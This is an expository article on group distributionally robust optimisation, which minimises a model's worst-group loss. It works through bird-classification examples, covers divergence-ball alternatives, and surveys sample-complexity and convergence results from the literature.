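# Group distributionally robust optimisation: minimising the worst-group loss, and how many samples it takes

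## What group DRO minimises and which shifts it covers

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a method of training machine-learning models on data that falls into known groups, such as patients from different hospitals or photographs of birds against different backgrounds. Ordinary training minimises the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, averaged over all the data. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group the model does worst on. People use it when they expect the mix of groups to change after training, or when they don't want the model to do well on a large group by doing badly on a small one. The method grew out of operations research on making decisions when probabilities are uncertain, and learning theorists have since worked out in some detail how much data it needs.

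### An example with two groups

For example, two models might sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, where 95% of the photographs show a bird against its usual background and 5% show it against the wrong one. Model A gets 2% of the first group wrong and 60% of the second, so its average error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. Model B gets 8% of the first group wrong and 10% of the second, for an average of 8.1%. Anyone who compares only the averages will choose model A.

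Now suppose the photographs come from a new source and the group proportions reverse. Neither model has changed, and the photographs within each group look the same as before. Model A's average error is now 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 60% = 57.1%, which is worse than tossing a coin, while model B's is 9.9%. With these numbers, model B has the lower average error whenever the second group makes up more than about 11% of the data.

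The expected loss of a model θ on group g, written L_g(θ), is its average loss over an endless supply of fresh examples from that group. The m groups are numbered from 1 to m. The example uses the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), so there the expected loss is the error rate. The n_g training samples from group g give only an estimate of L_g(θ).

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training set, so a group with 5% of the samples gets 5% of the weight. This is sensible if the proportions stay the same when the model is used. In a subpopulation shift, the group proportions change between training and use, but the distribution inside each group stays the same. The reversal above is an example, but a new camera that alters how every waterbird looks is not, because it changes the data inside the groups.

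### The objective

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the training distribution as a mixture of m groups and let the future distribution be any other mixture of the same groups. The objective is then

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where q = (q_1, …, q_m) is a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The inner maximum finds the mixture on which the model θ does worst, and the outer minimum chooses the model for which this worst case is least bad.

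There are infinitely many mixtures, but the inner maximum is easy to find, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. For any weights q,

Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) ≤ max_g L_g(θ),

and putting all the weight on the worst group gives equality. The maximum over all mixtures is therefore the worst-group loss, the largest of the m expected losses. (If several groups tie for worst, mixtures of those groups do equally badly, but none does worse.) For model A the worst-group loss is 0.60 and for model B it is 0.10, so group DRO prefers model B.

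The same inequality makes a bound on the worst-group loss useful, because the bound applies without anyone knowing or estimating the future group proportions. If a model's expected loss is at most 0.10 on every group, then it is also at most 0.10 on a half-and-half mixture, a 99-to-1 mixture, and a mixture that drifts from month to month.

For a fixed model, the maximum falls on a single group, but training on that group alone is not enough because the worst group can change as the model changes. A model trained only on birds against the wrong background might start to fail on the ordinary photographs, which would then be the worst group. At the solution two or more groups often tie, so the usual training algorithms keep a weight for every group and adjust the weights during training.

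Collecting more data and staying with ERM is not enough if the new data comes in the same proportions as the old. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) gives a small example in which ERM falls short even with infinitely many samples. The setting is federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices, or clients. Two clients supply equally many samples, and all the inputs are identical, so the model can only choose one probability for the label "1". The first client's label is always 1, while a fair coin flip decides the second's. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label.

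ERM predicts a probability of 3/4, the overall frequency of the label. Its loss is then log(4/3), about 0.29, on the first client and log(4/√3), about 0.84, on the second. A probability of 1/2 gives log 2, about 0.69, on both, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss. The gap of roughly 0.14 between the two worst-case losses doesn't shrink with more data, because ERM minimises the average loss rather than the worst-client loss.

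In the example, the worst-group solution lowers the second client's loss by 0.14 but raises the first client's from 0.29 to 0.69, so the average over the two rises from 0.56 to 0.69. The second client's labels are pure chance, so no model could get below 0.69 on that client's data. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how likely the second client's data is to dominate later. The objective ignores this likelihood and treats all mixtures as equally worth guarding against.

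### From neighbourhoods of the data to groups

The min-max idea is much older than its use on neural networks. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann credit it, as is usual, to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order before knowing the day's demand. Scarf assumed that the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. He found the distribution with that mean and variance that costs the vendor most, and then the order that minimises this highest cost (*A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations*, 2024).

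Group DRO keeps Scarf's min-max but changes the set of distributions over which the maximum is taken, usually called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. Scarf's set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. These can be very different, so the set includes some that ample data would rule out. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this led Ben-Tal and coauthors in 2013, and others after them, to use sets of all distributions close to a reference distribution, typically that of the training data.

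The most relevant version here is the divergence ball, which contains every future distribution q whose f-divergence from the training distribution p stays within a fixed limit. An f-divergence measures how far apart p and q are by averaging f(q/p) over p, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For example, f(x) = x log x gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, each training example gets its own weight, and the weights can take any values that average to 1 and keep the divergence within the limit. With 10,000 bird photographs in two groups, the divergence ball has 10,000 separate weights, while the mixtures in group DRO have two, one for each group.

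For classification, minimising the worst-case error over a divergence ball can fail to add any robustness. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that under the 0-1 loss this worst-case error and the ordinary error rank models in the same order, as long as the worst-case error is below 1, so minimising one also minimises the other.

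The two bird classifiers show why. Let the uncertainty set contain every reweighting that multiplies no photograph's weight by more than five. Each photograph has a loss of 0 or 1, so the worst reweighting shifts weight from the photographs the model gets right to those it gets wrong. Model A's error rises from 4.9% to 24.5% and model B's from 8.1% to 40.5%, so model A still ranks first. A Kullback–Leibler ball with a budget of 0.5, the value in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, gives about 37% for model A and 45% for model B. In both cases the worst-case error depends only on how many photographs a model gets wrong, so it makes no difference that model A's mistakes are mostly in one group. Models whose worst-case error reaches 1 are all tied and can't be ranked.

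In practice, training uses a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0-1 loss is not smooth. For binary classifiers, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of divergence-ball training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss function. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, so the smooth substitute does not give the method the intended robustness.

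Hu and colleagues address this by having the user sort the training examples into groups and requiring all examples in a group to share one weight. The worst-case weighting can then no longer increase the weight of the mistakes alone, because any extra weight on a group's wrong answers also applies to its right answers, so the equivalence with ordinary error no longer holds. They still limit the group weights by a divergence budget, so their set of distributions is smaller than the set of all mixtures of the groups.

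The experiments used linear models on eight datasets, with the class labels as groups. On Adult, a standard set of census records, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and a worst-case error over the permitted class proportions of 30.4%. Training with a divergence ball over individual examples gave practically the same model, with errors of 15.4% and 30.4%. Training with group weights lowered the worst-case error to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error to 18.7%. Group weights gave a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets. On the remaining one, satimage, the worst-case error was about the same as ERM's (39.6% against 39.5%), and the ordinary error rose from 25.2% to 32.2%.

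Label noise is another reason to distrust weights on single examples. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that an example can have a high loss merely because its label is noisy, and that optimising over a ball of distributions on pairs of inputs and labels will put extra weight on such examples. They let only the distribution of the inputs change, and protect every subpopulation above a chosen size without needing the groups to be specified. Their guarantee requires more data as the number of input features grows, because its convergence rate slows, though the method did better in their experiments than the rate suggests.

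The equivalence of Hu and colleagues concerns classification, so it does not count against divergence balls in general. In two stylised problems with hidden subpopulations, one of mean estimation and one of linear regression, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows that as the ball grows, the robust solution moves towards the one that minimises the worst subpopulation's loss. Group DRO is itself a ball under an unusual notion of distance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) recovers it as a special case of a formulation built on the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions on different spaces.

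### Choosing the groups and the yardstick

Statisticians had developed a group version for regression a little earlier. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, forecast the next minute of the euro–dollar exchange rate from the previous five minutes of twelve financial futures. Even with over half a million training observations for 60 coefficients, the least-squares fit did very well early in the training period, then got worse, and did much worse on later data. They then split the training period into three consecutive blocks and chose the coefficients that explain the most variance in the worst block. The forecasts became steadier, and the results on later data matched those in training.

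The objective here is explained variance in the worst group, measured as the improvement over always predicting zero. The natural alternative, the remaining error, is less stable because a small share of observations with unusual coefficients can change the solution a lot. With explained variance, if the groups' effects oppose each other so that some weighted average of their coefficients is zero, the best worst-case solution is to always predict zero.

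In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on Yelp reviews and got a perplexity of 32 on reviews (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When they trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Minimising the worst loss over every large enough collection of sentences did not solve this, because the hardest sentences include ungrammatical ones, and a model that does equally well on all sentences has to give nonsense a high probability. The researchers therefore defined the groups by topic.

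Grouping by topic was not enough. Long news stories are less predictable than reviews, so the raw loss made training concentrate almost entirely on the news stories, even where the model had nothing left to learn. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of the best loss attainable on each topic. With this change, perplexity on the reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training on the mixture. The plain worst-group loss makes no such correction, so when some groups are inherently harder than others, it can concentrate training on a group that can't improve.

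Mohri and colleagues consider all mixtures of clients because the training proportions in federated learning may be a poor guide to who will use the model. Phones take part in training when they are charging or online, for example. They imagine a model trained on expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical people, and then deployed mostly on phones where that share is 5%. Their framework takes the maximum loss over all mixtures of clients or over any chosen subset of those mixtures. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also assumes that the mixture weights are unknown and may differ from each client's share of the samples.

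Sagawa and colleagues combined these pieces into the form given above, with the raw loss and every mixture allowed. They defined each group by a label and a spurious attribute, a feature such as the background of a photograph that is correlated with the label in training but doesn't determine it. For example, if the labels are two kinds of bird and there are two backgrounds, there are four groups. The training data must record the group of each example, but the model isn't given the group when it makes a prediction.

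The groups have to be chosen in advance, and this may be the weakest point of group DRO. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) examines a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The model's error varies much more across combinations of age and race than you would expect from either variable alone. If a hospital grouped its patients by race alone, the worst-group loss would not protect against a shift towards older patients of one race, because that shift would happen within a group.

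### What a sample bound counts

The losses so far have been expected losses, but a learner has only samples. The sample complexity of group DRO is the number of samples needed to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose worst-group loss is within ε of the lowest attained by any model in the class. For example, if that lowest loss is 0.10, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, then a learner with enough samples has at least a 95% chance of finding a model with a worst-group loss of at most 0.12. The guarantee is relative to the best model in the class, which may itself be poor. If the lowest loss were 0.40, the guarantee would be only 0.42.

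An upper bound on the sample complexity is a number of samples with which some algorithm succeeds. A lower bound is a number of samples below which no algorithm can succeed on every problem of the given kind. When the two bounds are close, they determine roughly how much data the task needs.

The answer also depends on how flexible the class of models is, since a flexible class has more ways to fit a sample by luck. For yes/no classifiers, the standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, d. It is the largest number of points for which some set of that size, though not necessarily every set, can be labelled in every possible way by classifiers in the class. Classifiers on a line that label everything right of some threshold "yes" have d = 1, because they can label a single point either way but can never label the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no".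 Classifiers that label only the points inside an interval "yes" have d = 2, because they can label two points in any way but can't label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no". Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line have d = 3.

Finally, a bound depends on how the learner gets its samples. In the fixed-dataset setting, it receives a fixed number n_g from each group g. With on-demand sampling, it chooses during training which group to sample next. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies both situations, with a different goal for each. When samples are freely available from every group, the goal is to find how few are enough. If each group has a fixed sample budget, it is to find how far the loss on each group can be reduced within that budget.

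Bounds for a fixed dataset and bounds for on-demand sampling are easy to confuse, because both can be stated as a total number of samples. In the bird example, a collection of 10,000 photographs in the original proportions has only about 500 of birds against the wrong background. A learner that samples on demand could take 5,000 of its 10,000 photographs from that group, or 9,000 if the group turned out to be the hard one. A theorem that 10,000 on-demand samples are enough therefore does not guarantee that the first collection is enough. Waterbirds, the dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built from such photographs, has 4,795 training examples, of which 56 are in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. Using an on-demand bound there would require making more pictures of that group.

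## Theory for a fixed dataset: the smallest group sets the limit

For a fixed dataset, the theory depends on how close a group's training loss is to its expected loss L_g(θ). Waterbirds has only 56 training examples of waterbirds on land, so the two losses can differ greatly for that group.

### One model and one group

Take a single model, chosen before anyone has looked at the data. Its training loss on group g, written L̂_g(θ), is the fraction of the group's photographs that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, gives

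P(|L̂_g(θ) − L_g(θ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2 n_g t²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives t = √(log(2/δ) / (2n_g)). For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and n_g = 56, t is about 0.18. A model that gets 11 of the 56 photographs wrong, or 20%, could therefore have a true error anywhere between about 2% and 38%. The same calculation for the average error over all 4,795 training images gives ±2 percentage points.

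Reducing the uncertainty on the smallest group to ±5 points takes n_g = log(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 738 photographs. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the dataset, so a dataset with the same mix would need about 63,000 photographs in total. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any error rate. For an error near 10%, the normal approximation gives about ±8 points with 56 photographs, which is still too wide to tell a 10% error from a 15% one.

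### From one model to a whole class

Training makes matters worse because it picks the model by its results on these same photographs. Suppose a thousand models each have a true error of 30% on the group and make their mistakes independently. A typical model gets about 17 of the 56 photographs wrong, but there is roughly an 85% chance that at least one of the thousand gets seven or fewer wrong, for an apparent error of 12.5% or less. Training would pick a lucky model like that, and its error on new photographs would still be 30%.

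A bound for training therefore has to hold for every model in the class at once, which learning theorists call uniform convergence. With N models, the chance that at least one is off by t or more is at most N times the chance for a single model. This union bound replaces log(2/δ) with log(2N/δ). For a thousand models, the uncertainty from 56 photographs grows from ±18 to ±31 points, and reaching ±5 points takes about 2,100 photographs of the group instead of 738.

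Most classes contain infinitely many models, but many of them make identical predictions on a finite sample. A class with VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n is at least d, so log N becomes roughly d log(n/d). The proof compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so it only counts labellings of finitely many points. A more careful argument removes the factor log(n/d).

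Going from one group to m groups takes another union bound, with a failure probability of δ/m for each group. There is then a constant C such that, if every group has

n_g ≥ C (d + log(m/δ)) / ε²

samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the generalisation gap is at most ε/2 for every model on every group.

Now let θ̂ be the model with the lowest worst-group loss on the training data, and θ* the model with the lowest expected worst-group loss. Then

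max_g L_g(θ̂) ≤ max_g L̂_g(θ̂) + ε/2 ≤ max_g L̂_g(θ*) + ε/2 ≤ max_g L_g(θ*) + ε.

The outer inequalities follow from the bound on the gap, and the middle one holds because no model has a lower worst-group loss than θ̂ on the training data. So the worst-group loss of θ̂ is within ε of the best achievable.

The number of groups has little effect on how many samples each group needs, since going from 4 groups to 400 adds only 4.6 to d + log(m/δ). But every group needs its own n_g samples. If a random sample comes from the rarest group with probability p, the total needed is about C(d + log(m/δ)) / (pε²), plus a small margin because the number of samples from that group varies by chance. With m equally common groups, p is 1/m, so the total grows roughly as m times d, although on-demand sampling can reduce it.

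These totals get very large for flexible models. The last layer of the ResNet50 image network in Sagawa's experiments takes 2,048 features as input, and a linear classifier on that many features has d = 2,049. With ε = 0.05 and C = 1, the formula gives about 820,000 photographs of the smallest group and 70 million overall. These sample sizes are enough even for the least favourable data, and a real problem may need far fewer.

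Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a version with explicit constants. The gap on each group is at most 9√(D/n_g), where D combines the complexity of the models, the complexity of the groups and log(8/δ). Even for one fixed model and one group of 56 samples, this bound is 2.7 at 95% confidence, although the loss can't exceed 1. The theorem is useful for understanding how the gap shrinks as n_g grows, but not for calculating an error bar on a dataset like Waterbirds.

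### A bound for each mixture

Mohri and colleagues bound the gap for each mixture of the groups. For mixture weights q, write L_q(θ) for the weighted average Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), and L̂_q(θ) for the same average of the training losses. Leaving out a small rounding term, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model and every permitted mixture,

L_q(θ) ≤ L̂_q(θ) + 2R_q + M √( s(q) log(K/δ) / (2n) ).

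M is the largest possible loss, and n is the total number of samples. R_q is a weighted Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs attached to the samples. K is the number of mixtures in a grid fine enough to approximate all the permitted ones. If the only permitted mixtures are the m single groups, K = m.

The group sizes enter through the skewness, s(q) = n Σ_g q_g²/n_g. It equals 1 when q matches the training proportions, and the bound is then the ordinary one for n samples. Otherwise n/s(q) acts as an effective sample size. For the collection of 10,000 bird photographs with 500 in the second group, it is 10,000 for the original mix, 1,900 for a half-and-half mix and 500 for a mix with only the second group. For a binary loss with VC dimension d, R_q also shrinks with n/s(q), up to a logarithm. In general, if all the weight is on group g, the skewness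 is n/n_g and the last term shrinks as 1/√n_g. (The paper prints 1/n_g for this skewness, but its own definition gives n/n_g.)

The reason is in the proof, which depends on how much the result can change when one sample is replaced. Replacing one photograph of a waterbird on land can change the training error on that group by 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points, but can change the average training error by only 0.02 points.

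Zhang and colleagues object that the convergence rate depends on the smallest number of samples and is the same for every distribution, so a group with thousands of samples gets no better guarantee than a group with 56. This objection is fair for the worst-case guarantee, but the inequality above gives different bounds for different mixtures before one takes the maximum over them. Their algorithms for unequal sample budgets give faster rates to groups with more data.

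Mohri and colleagues also use the skewness in training. They subtract a penalty from the objective for mixtures far from the training proportions, so that the maximum is less likely to fall on a mixture whose loss is poorly estimated. They also suggest merging clients into clusters when many clients have little data each. Both changes make the estimates more reliable but weaken the protection against a shift towards a rare group. By contrast, the C/√n_g adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues puts more weight on small groups.

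### A limit for every algorithm

All of these are upper bounds, so they don't rule out an algorithm that needs fewer samples from the rare group. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove that without further assumptions about the data, there is often no such algorithm.

In their deliberately simple setting, each input is a number between 0 and 1 with a yes/no label. A majority group has n_maj samples and a minority group has n_min. The learner is given each sample's group, and the test data is split equally between the two groups. The only restriction is that certain probabilities change slowly as the input changes (a Lipschitz condition), which replaces the assumption of a class with a fixed VC dimension. They measure the excess error, which is the error above that of the best possible classifier.

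Suppose first that the groups are the labels themselves, say many cats and few dogs. Then for any algorithm there is a problem on which its expected excess error is at least

1 / (600 n_min^(1/3)).

The limit does not depend on the number of majority samples. Suppose cats are the majority and dogs the minority. Classifying an input requires comparing how common it is among cats with how common it is among dogs, and even infinitely many cat samples would determine only how common it is among cats.

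A simple method attains this rate. It first undersamples, discarding majority samples at random until the groups are equal in size. Then it divides the interval into bins and predicts the more frequent label in each bin. With B bins, the error from giving every point in a bin the same prediction is of order 1/B, and the error from having only about n_min/B samples per bin is of order √(B/n_min). These errors balance when B is about n_min^(1/3), which makes both of order 1/n_min^(1/3). At this rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority samples.

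The constant is too small for the lower bound to give a useful number. With n_min = 56, the bound is only 0.04 percentage points. It matters because it doesn't shrink when only the majority group grows. Bounds from earlier work on classification that weights errors unequally get the effect of imbalance backwards when applied here, predicting that the problem gets easier as imbalance increases.

Chatterji and colleagues tested the trend on images of cats and dogs from CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. They started with 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, kept a fifth of the images for validation, and trained convolutional networks with losses that give the rare class more weight. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points. Adding only cats helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both at the original five-to-one ratio did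 less than 2 points better than adding only dogs. Results with group DRO were similar. This is only one pair of classes in one dataset, but the neural networks did behave as the one-dimensional theory predicts.

### When data from other groups helps

The result changes if the groups differ only in which inputs are common, while the relation between input and label is the same in both. A majority sample can then help with the minority group, provided it falls where minority inputs also fall. Chatterji and colleagues measure this by the overlap τ, which is 1 minus the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to any set of inputs). It is 0 for groups with no inputs in common and 1 for identical groups. The lower bound becomes

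1 / (200 (n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ)^(1/3)).

With 500 minority and 9,500 majority samples, the quantity under the cube root is 1,000 when τ = 0, the size of the undersampled dataset. It is 1,450 when τ = 0.05, 5,500 when τ = 0.5 and 10,000 when τ = 1. Majority samples start to matter once τ is well above n_min/n_maj, here about 0.05. Undersampling has the rate 1/n_min^(1/3) whatever the overlap, so it may waste useful data when the overlap is large.

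In Waterbirds the overlap between the groups is practically zero, because no photograph shows both a land and a water background. But a waterbird's beak looks the same in front of either, so a model that uses the beak can learn about waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. The slow-change assumption leaves out this kind of structure, so the lower bound doesn't rule out such learning. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that an algorithm has to exploit some structure in the shift to beat undersampling. A likely example in their comparison of published results is MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where undersampling gives a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% and the best method gives 78.0%.

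Awasthi, Kale and Pensia (2024), in *Semi-supervised Group DRO*, construct an example in which related groups help greatly, but minimising the worst training loss still fails. The task is to predict a number y from d features x with a linear model and squared loss. In one large group y = u·x for an unknown unit vector u, and in another large group y = −u·x. A third group has few samples, follows one of these two rules, and has much larger inputs, with standard deviation σ.

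If the third group has fewer than d samples, some linear models fit all of them perfectly and are still badly wrong on new ones. Dropping the third group from training doesn't work either. The two large groups pull the model in opposite directions, so the best compromise between them is to predict zero, which gives a loss of 100 on the third group when σ = 10. The best achievable worst-group loss is about 3.3.

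But the learner can get u from the large groups, so it needs only one labelled example to find out which sign applies. In a simulation with d = 20, minimising the worst training loss needed nearly 20 labelled examples from the small group to get close to the best value, while the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues needed one. The algorithm uses the best model of a suitable large group to label unlabelled samples from the small one. This works only if some large group's best model also does well on the small group, and users need a reason to believe that before relying on the algorithm.

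### Overlapping groups with separate targets

If the groups need different models, any single model in the class may do badly on some of them. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, set a stricter target than group DRO does. Given a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a benchmark class H, the learner must find a predictor f with

L_g(f) ≤ min over h in H of L_g(h) + ε for every group g.

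Each group's benchmark is thus the best model in H for that group alone, so an inherently difficult group has a more lenient target. A predictor that meets this condition also comes within ε of the best worst-group loss achievable in H, because no model in H can have a lower loss on a group than that group's best model.

Rothblum and Yona consider two groups, S and T, each with a different straight boundary that separates its labels almost perfectly. If S is small, the boundary for T has a low average error, so ordinary learning accepts it even though it may fail on S. If the groups don't overlap, the learner can use each group's own boundary. If an input belongs to both groups and the boundaries give it different labels, the learner has to combine the boundaries, and the resulting classifier usually lies outside H.

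Here a group is a set of inputs, so the predictor can tell which groups an input belongs to. "Photographs with a land background" qualifies, but "waterbirds on land" does not, because membership depends on the label the model must predict. The guarantee is weak for a group if every classifier in H does badly on it, because the condition is then easy to meet.

Rothblum and Yona show that the number of samples need only grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and of the number of models in H, but their bound depends steeply on the other quantities. When the rarest group has probability γ, Tosh and Hsu put the number of samples at order 1/(ε⁸δ⁴γ), ignoring logarithms, and they give two algorithms that need fewer.

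The simpler of these, Prepend, starts with the model that has the lowest average training loss. It then repeatedly looks for a group on which some model in H beats the current predictor by more than a set margin, and adds a rule to the top of the list that uses that model for inputs in that group. Each new rule lowers the average training loss by at least the group's share of the data times the margin, so the process must stop. The number of samples is of order log(|G||H|/δ) / (ε³γ²), where |G| and |H| are the numbers of groups and models.

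Their more complicated algorithm treats every pair of a group and a model as an expert who gives advice only on inputs from that group, and learns how far to trust each one. It needs samples of order

log(|G||H|/δ) / (γε²),

which matches the basic derivation, with γ in place of p and log |H| in place of d. With ε = 0.05 and a rarest group as rare as the one in Waterbirds, Prepend's bound is about 1,700 times as large, constants aside. Neither algorithm is obviously practical, because both may have to go through all the groups and models one by one.

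### When every group has a perfect classifier

The factor 1/ε² arises because an error rate strictly between 0 and 1 is hard to measure, and it shrinks if some model in H makes no mistakes on the group. A model with a true error above ε classifies all n_g random samples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n_g, which falls exponentially as n_g grows. A fixed model that gets 59 out of 59 photographs right has a true error below 5% with 95% confidence, whereas Hoeffding's inequality needed 738 photographs to estimate the error to within ±5 percentage points.

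Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, work out this case for multi-group learning. They assume that H contains a perfect classifier for each group, though not necessarily the same one for all. Tosh and Hsu had obtained the faster rate for finitely many groups, and the new result extends it to infinite collections with a finite VC dimension d_G. The number of samples is of order

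((d_H + d_G) log(1/(γε)) + log(1/δ)) / (γε),

where d_H is the VC dimension of H. The error on a group then falls roughly as 1/n_g instead of 1/√n_g.

The method runs ERM over a larger class than H, made up of every function that, on each group, agrees with some model in H. Ardeshir and colleagues show that this class can have infinite VC dimension even when H and the groups have small VC dimension. Ordinary theory gives no guarantee for ERM over such a class. The method still works because its proof only requires counting mistakes within one group at a time, and within a group every function in the class agrees with a model in H.

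Finding such a function is NP-hard even when there are few groups and it is easy to fit a model from H to any data, so most computer scientists doubt that an efficient algorithm exists. Ardeshir and colleagues therefore also consider fitting a model to each group separately and then combining the models as Tosh and Hsu do. This is efficient if there aren't too many groups and each one is easy to fit.

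A few wrong labels in the data are enough to break the assumption of perfect classifiers. When it holds, the faster rate cuts the data needed by a factor of about 20 at ε = 0.05, but γ stays in the denominator, so a group half as common still needs about twice as much data overall. Ardeshir and colleagues note that all multi-group algorithms share this dependence, and that avoiding it requires accepting a larger error on the rarer groups.

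## Theory for convex losses: choosing which group to sample

With on-demand sampling, a rare group no longer increases the total number of samples needed, but the learner has to decide how many to draw from each group, and when. The answers are most precise for convex losses. A loss is convex if averaging the parameters of two models always gives a model whose loss is no higher than the average of their two losses. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but neural networks generally don't, and the 0-1 loss isn't convex either.

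### A game between a model and a set of weights

The group DRO objective describes a game. One player picks a model θ to make the weighted loss φ(θ, q) = Σ_g q_g L_g(θ) small, and the other picks the group weights q to make it large. Sagawa and colleagues train a model by playing many rounds of this game, with a small adjustment on each side in every round. In the form that their convergence proof covers, a round has three steps:

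1. Draw one of the m groups, each with probability 1/m, and take one sample from it. Call the group g and the model's loss on the sample ℓ.
2. Move the model's parameters down the gradient of ℓ, with step size η_θ × m q_g.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × m ℓ), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

The user chooses the small numbers η_θ and η_q. The factor m compensates for the fact that each group comes up only once in m rounds on average. (The published pseudocode updates the weights first and uses the new ones for the model step, which makes little difference when the steps are small.)

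Suppose the four Waterbirds groups each have weight 0.25 and η_q = 0.1. The algorithm draws waterbirds on land, and the model's loss on the sampled photograph is 0.9. Since m q_g = 1, the model takes an ordinary gradient step. The group's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.36), or 1.43, to 0.358. The four weights add up to 1.108, so rescaling leaves waterbirds on land with 0.323 and the other groups with 0.226 each.

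In the next round, the algorithm draws landbirds on land, with a loss of only 0.1. The group's weight is 0.226, so the model step is 4 × 0.226 = 0.90 times an ordinary one. The weight rises by 4% before rescaling and ends at 0.233, while the weight of waterbirds on land falls to 0.320. A drawn group's weight never falls in that round, but over many rounds the groups with high losses gain weight at the expense of the rest.

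Oren and colleagues trained their topic-based language models with an earlier algorithm that picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. That algorithm had no convergence guarantee, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

### From regret to excess loss

The analysis of such games rests on regret, which measures how much worse a player did over T rounds than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. For the model and the weights the regrets are

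R_θ = Σ_t φ(θ_t, q_t) − min over θ of Σ_t φ(θ, q_t),

R_q = max over q of Σ_t φ(θ_t, q) − Σ_t φ(θ_t, q_t).

The algorithm returns θ̄, the average of the models from all T rounds. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, bound its worst-group loss in a few lines:

max_g L_g(θ̄) ≤ max over q of (1/T) Σ_t φ(θ_t, q)

= R_q/T + (1/T) Σ_t φ(θ_t, q_t)

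= R_q/T + R_θ/T + min over θ of (1/T) Σ_t φ(θ, q_t)

≤ (R_q + R_θ)/T + min over θ of max_g L_g(θ).

The first inequality follows from convexity, which ensures that the averaged model's loss is at most the average of the models' losses. The two equalities only substitute the definitions of regret. The last line holds because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them. So the excess worst-group loss is at most the sum of the two average regrets. If the regrets are 20 and 30 after 1,000 rounds, θ̄ is within 0.05 of the best achievable worst-group loss.

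Both regrets grow more slowly than T. Let G be the length of the steepest gradient, D the largest distance between two models in the class, and M the largest possible loss. Gradient descent has regret at most GD√T. The exponential weight update has regret at most M√(2T log m) if it is given the loss of every group in every round. Dividing the regrets by T gives an error that shrinks as 1/√T, so reaching an excess of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

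### Losing a factor of m and getting it back

With uniform sampling, the correction factor can make the estimated losses and gradients up to m times as large, so both regret bounds grow by a factor of m. The error shrinks only as 1/√T, so offsetting this increase takes m² times as many rounds. With G, D and M fixed, the guarantee of Sagawa and colleagues therefore requires on the order of m² log m / ε² samples.

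Zhang and colleagues remove one factor of m by sampling from every group in every round. This needs no correction factor and reduces the number of rounds to order log m / ε². Each round uses m samples, so the total is order m log m / ε². The method is stochastic mirror descent, a family of gradient methods whose steps are adapted to the shape of the set being optimised over. Its update for the group weights is the same exponential update as before.

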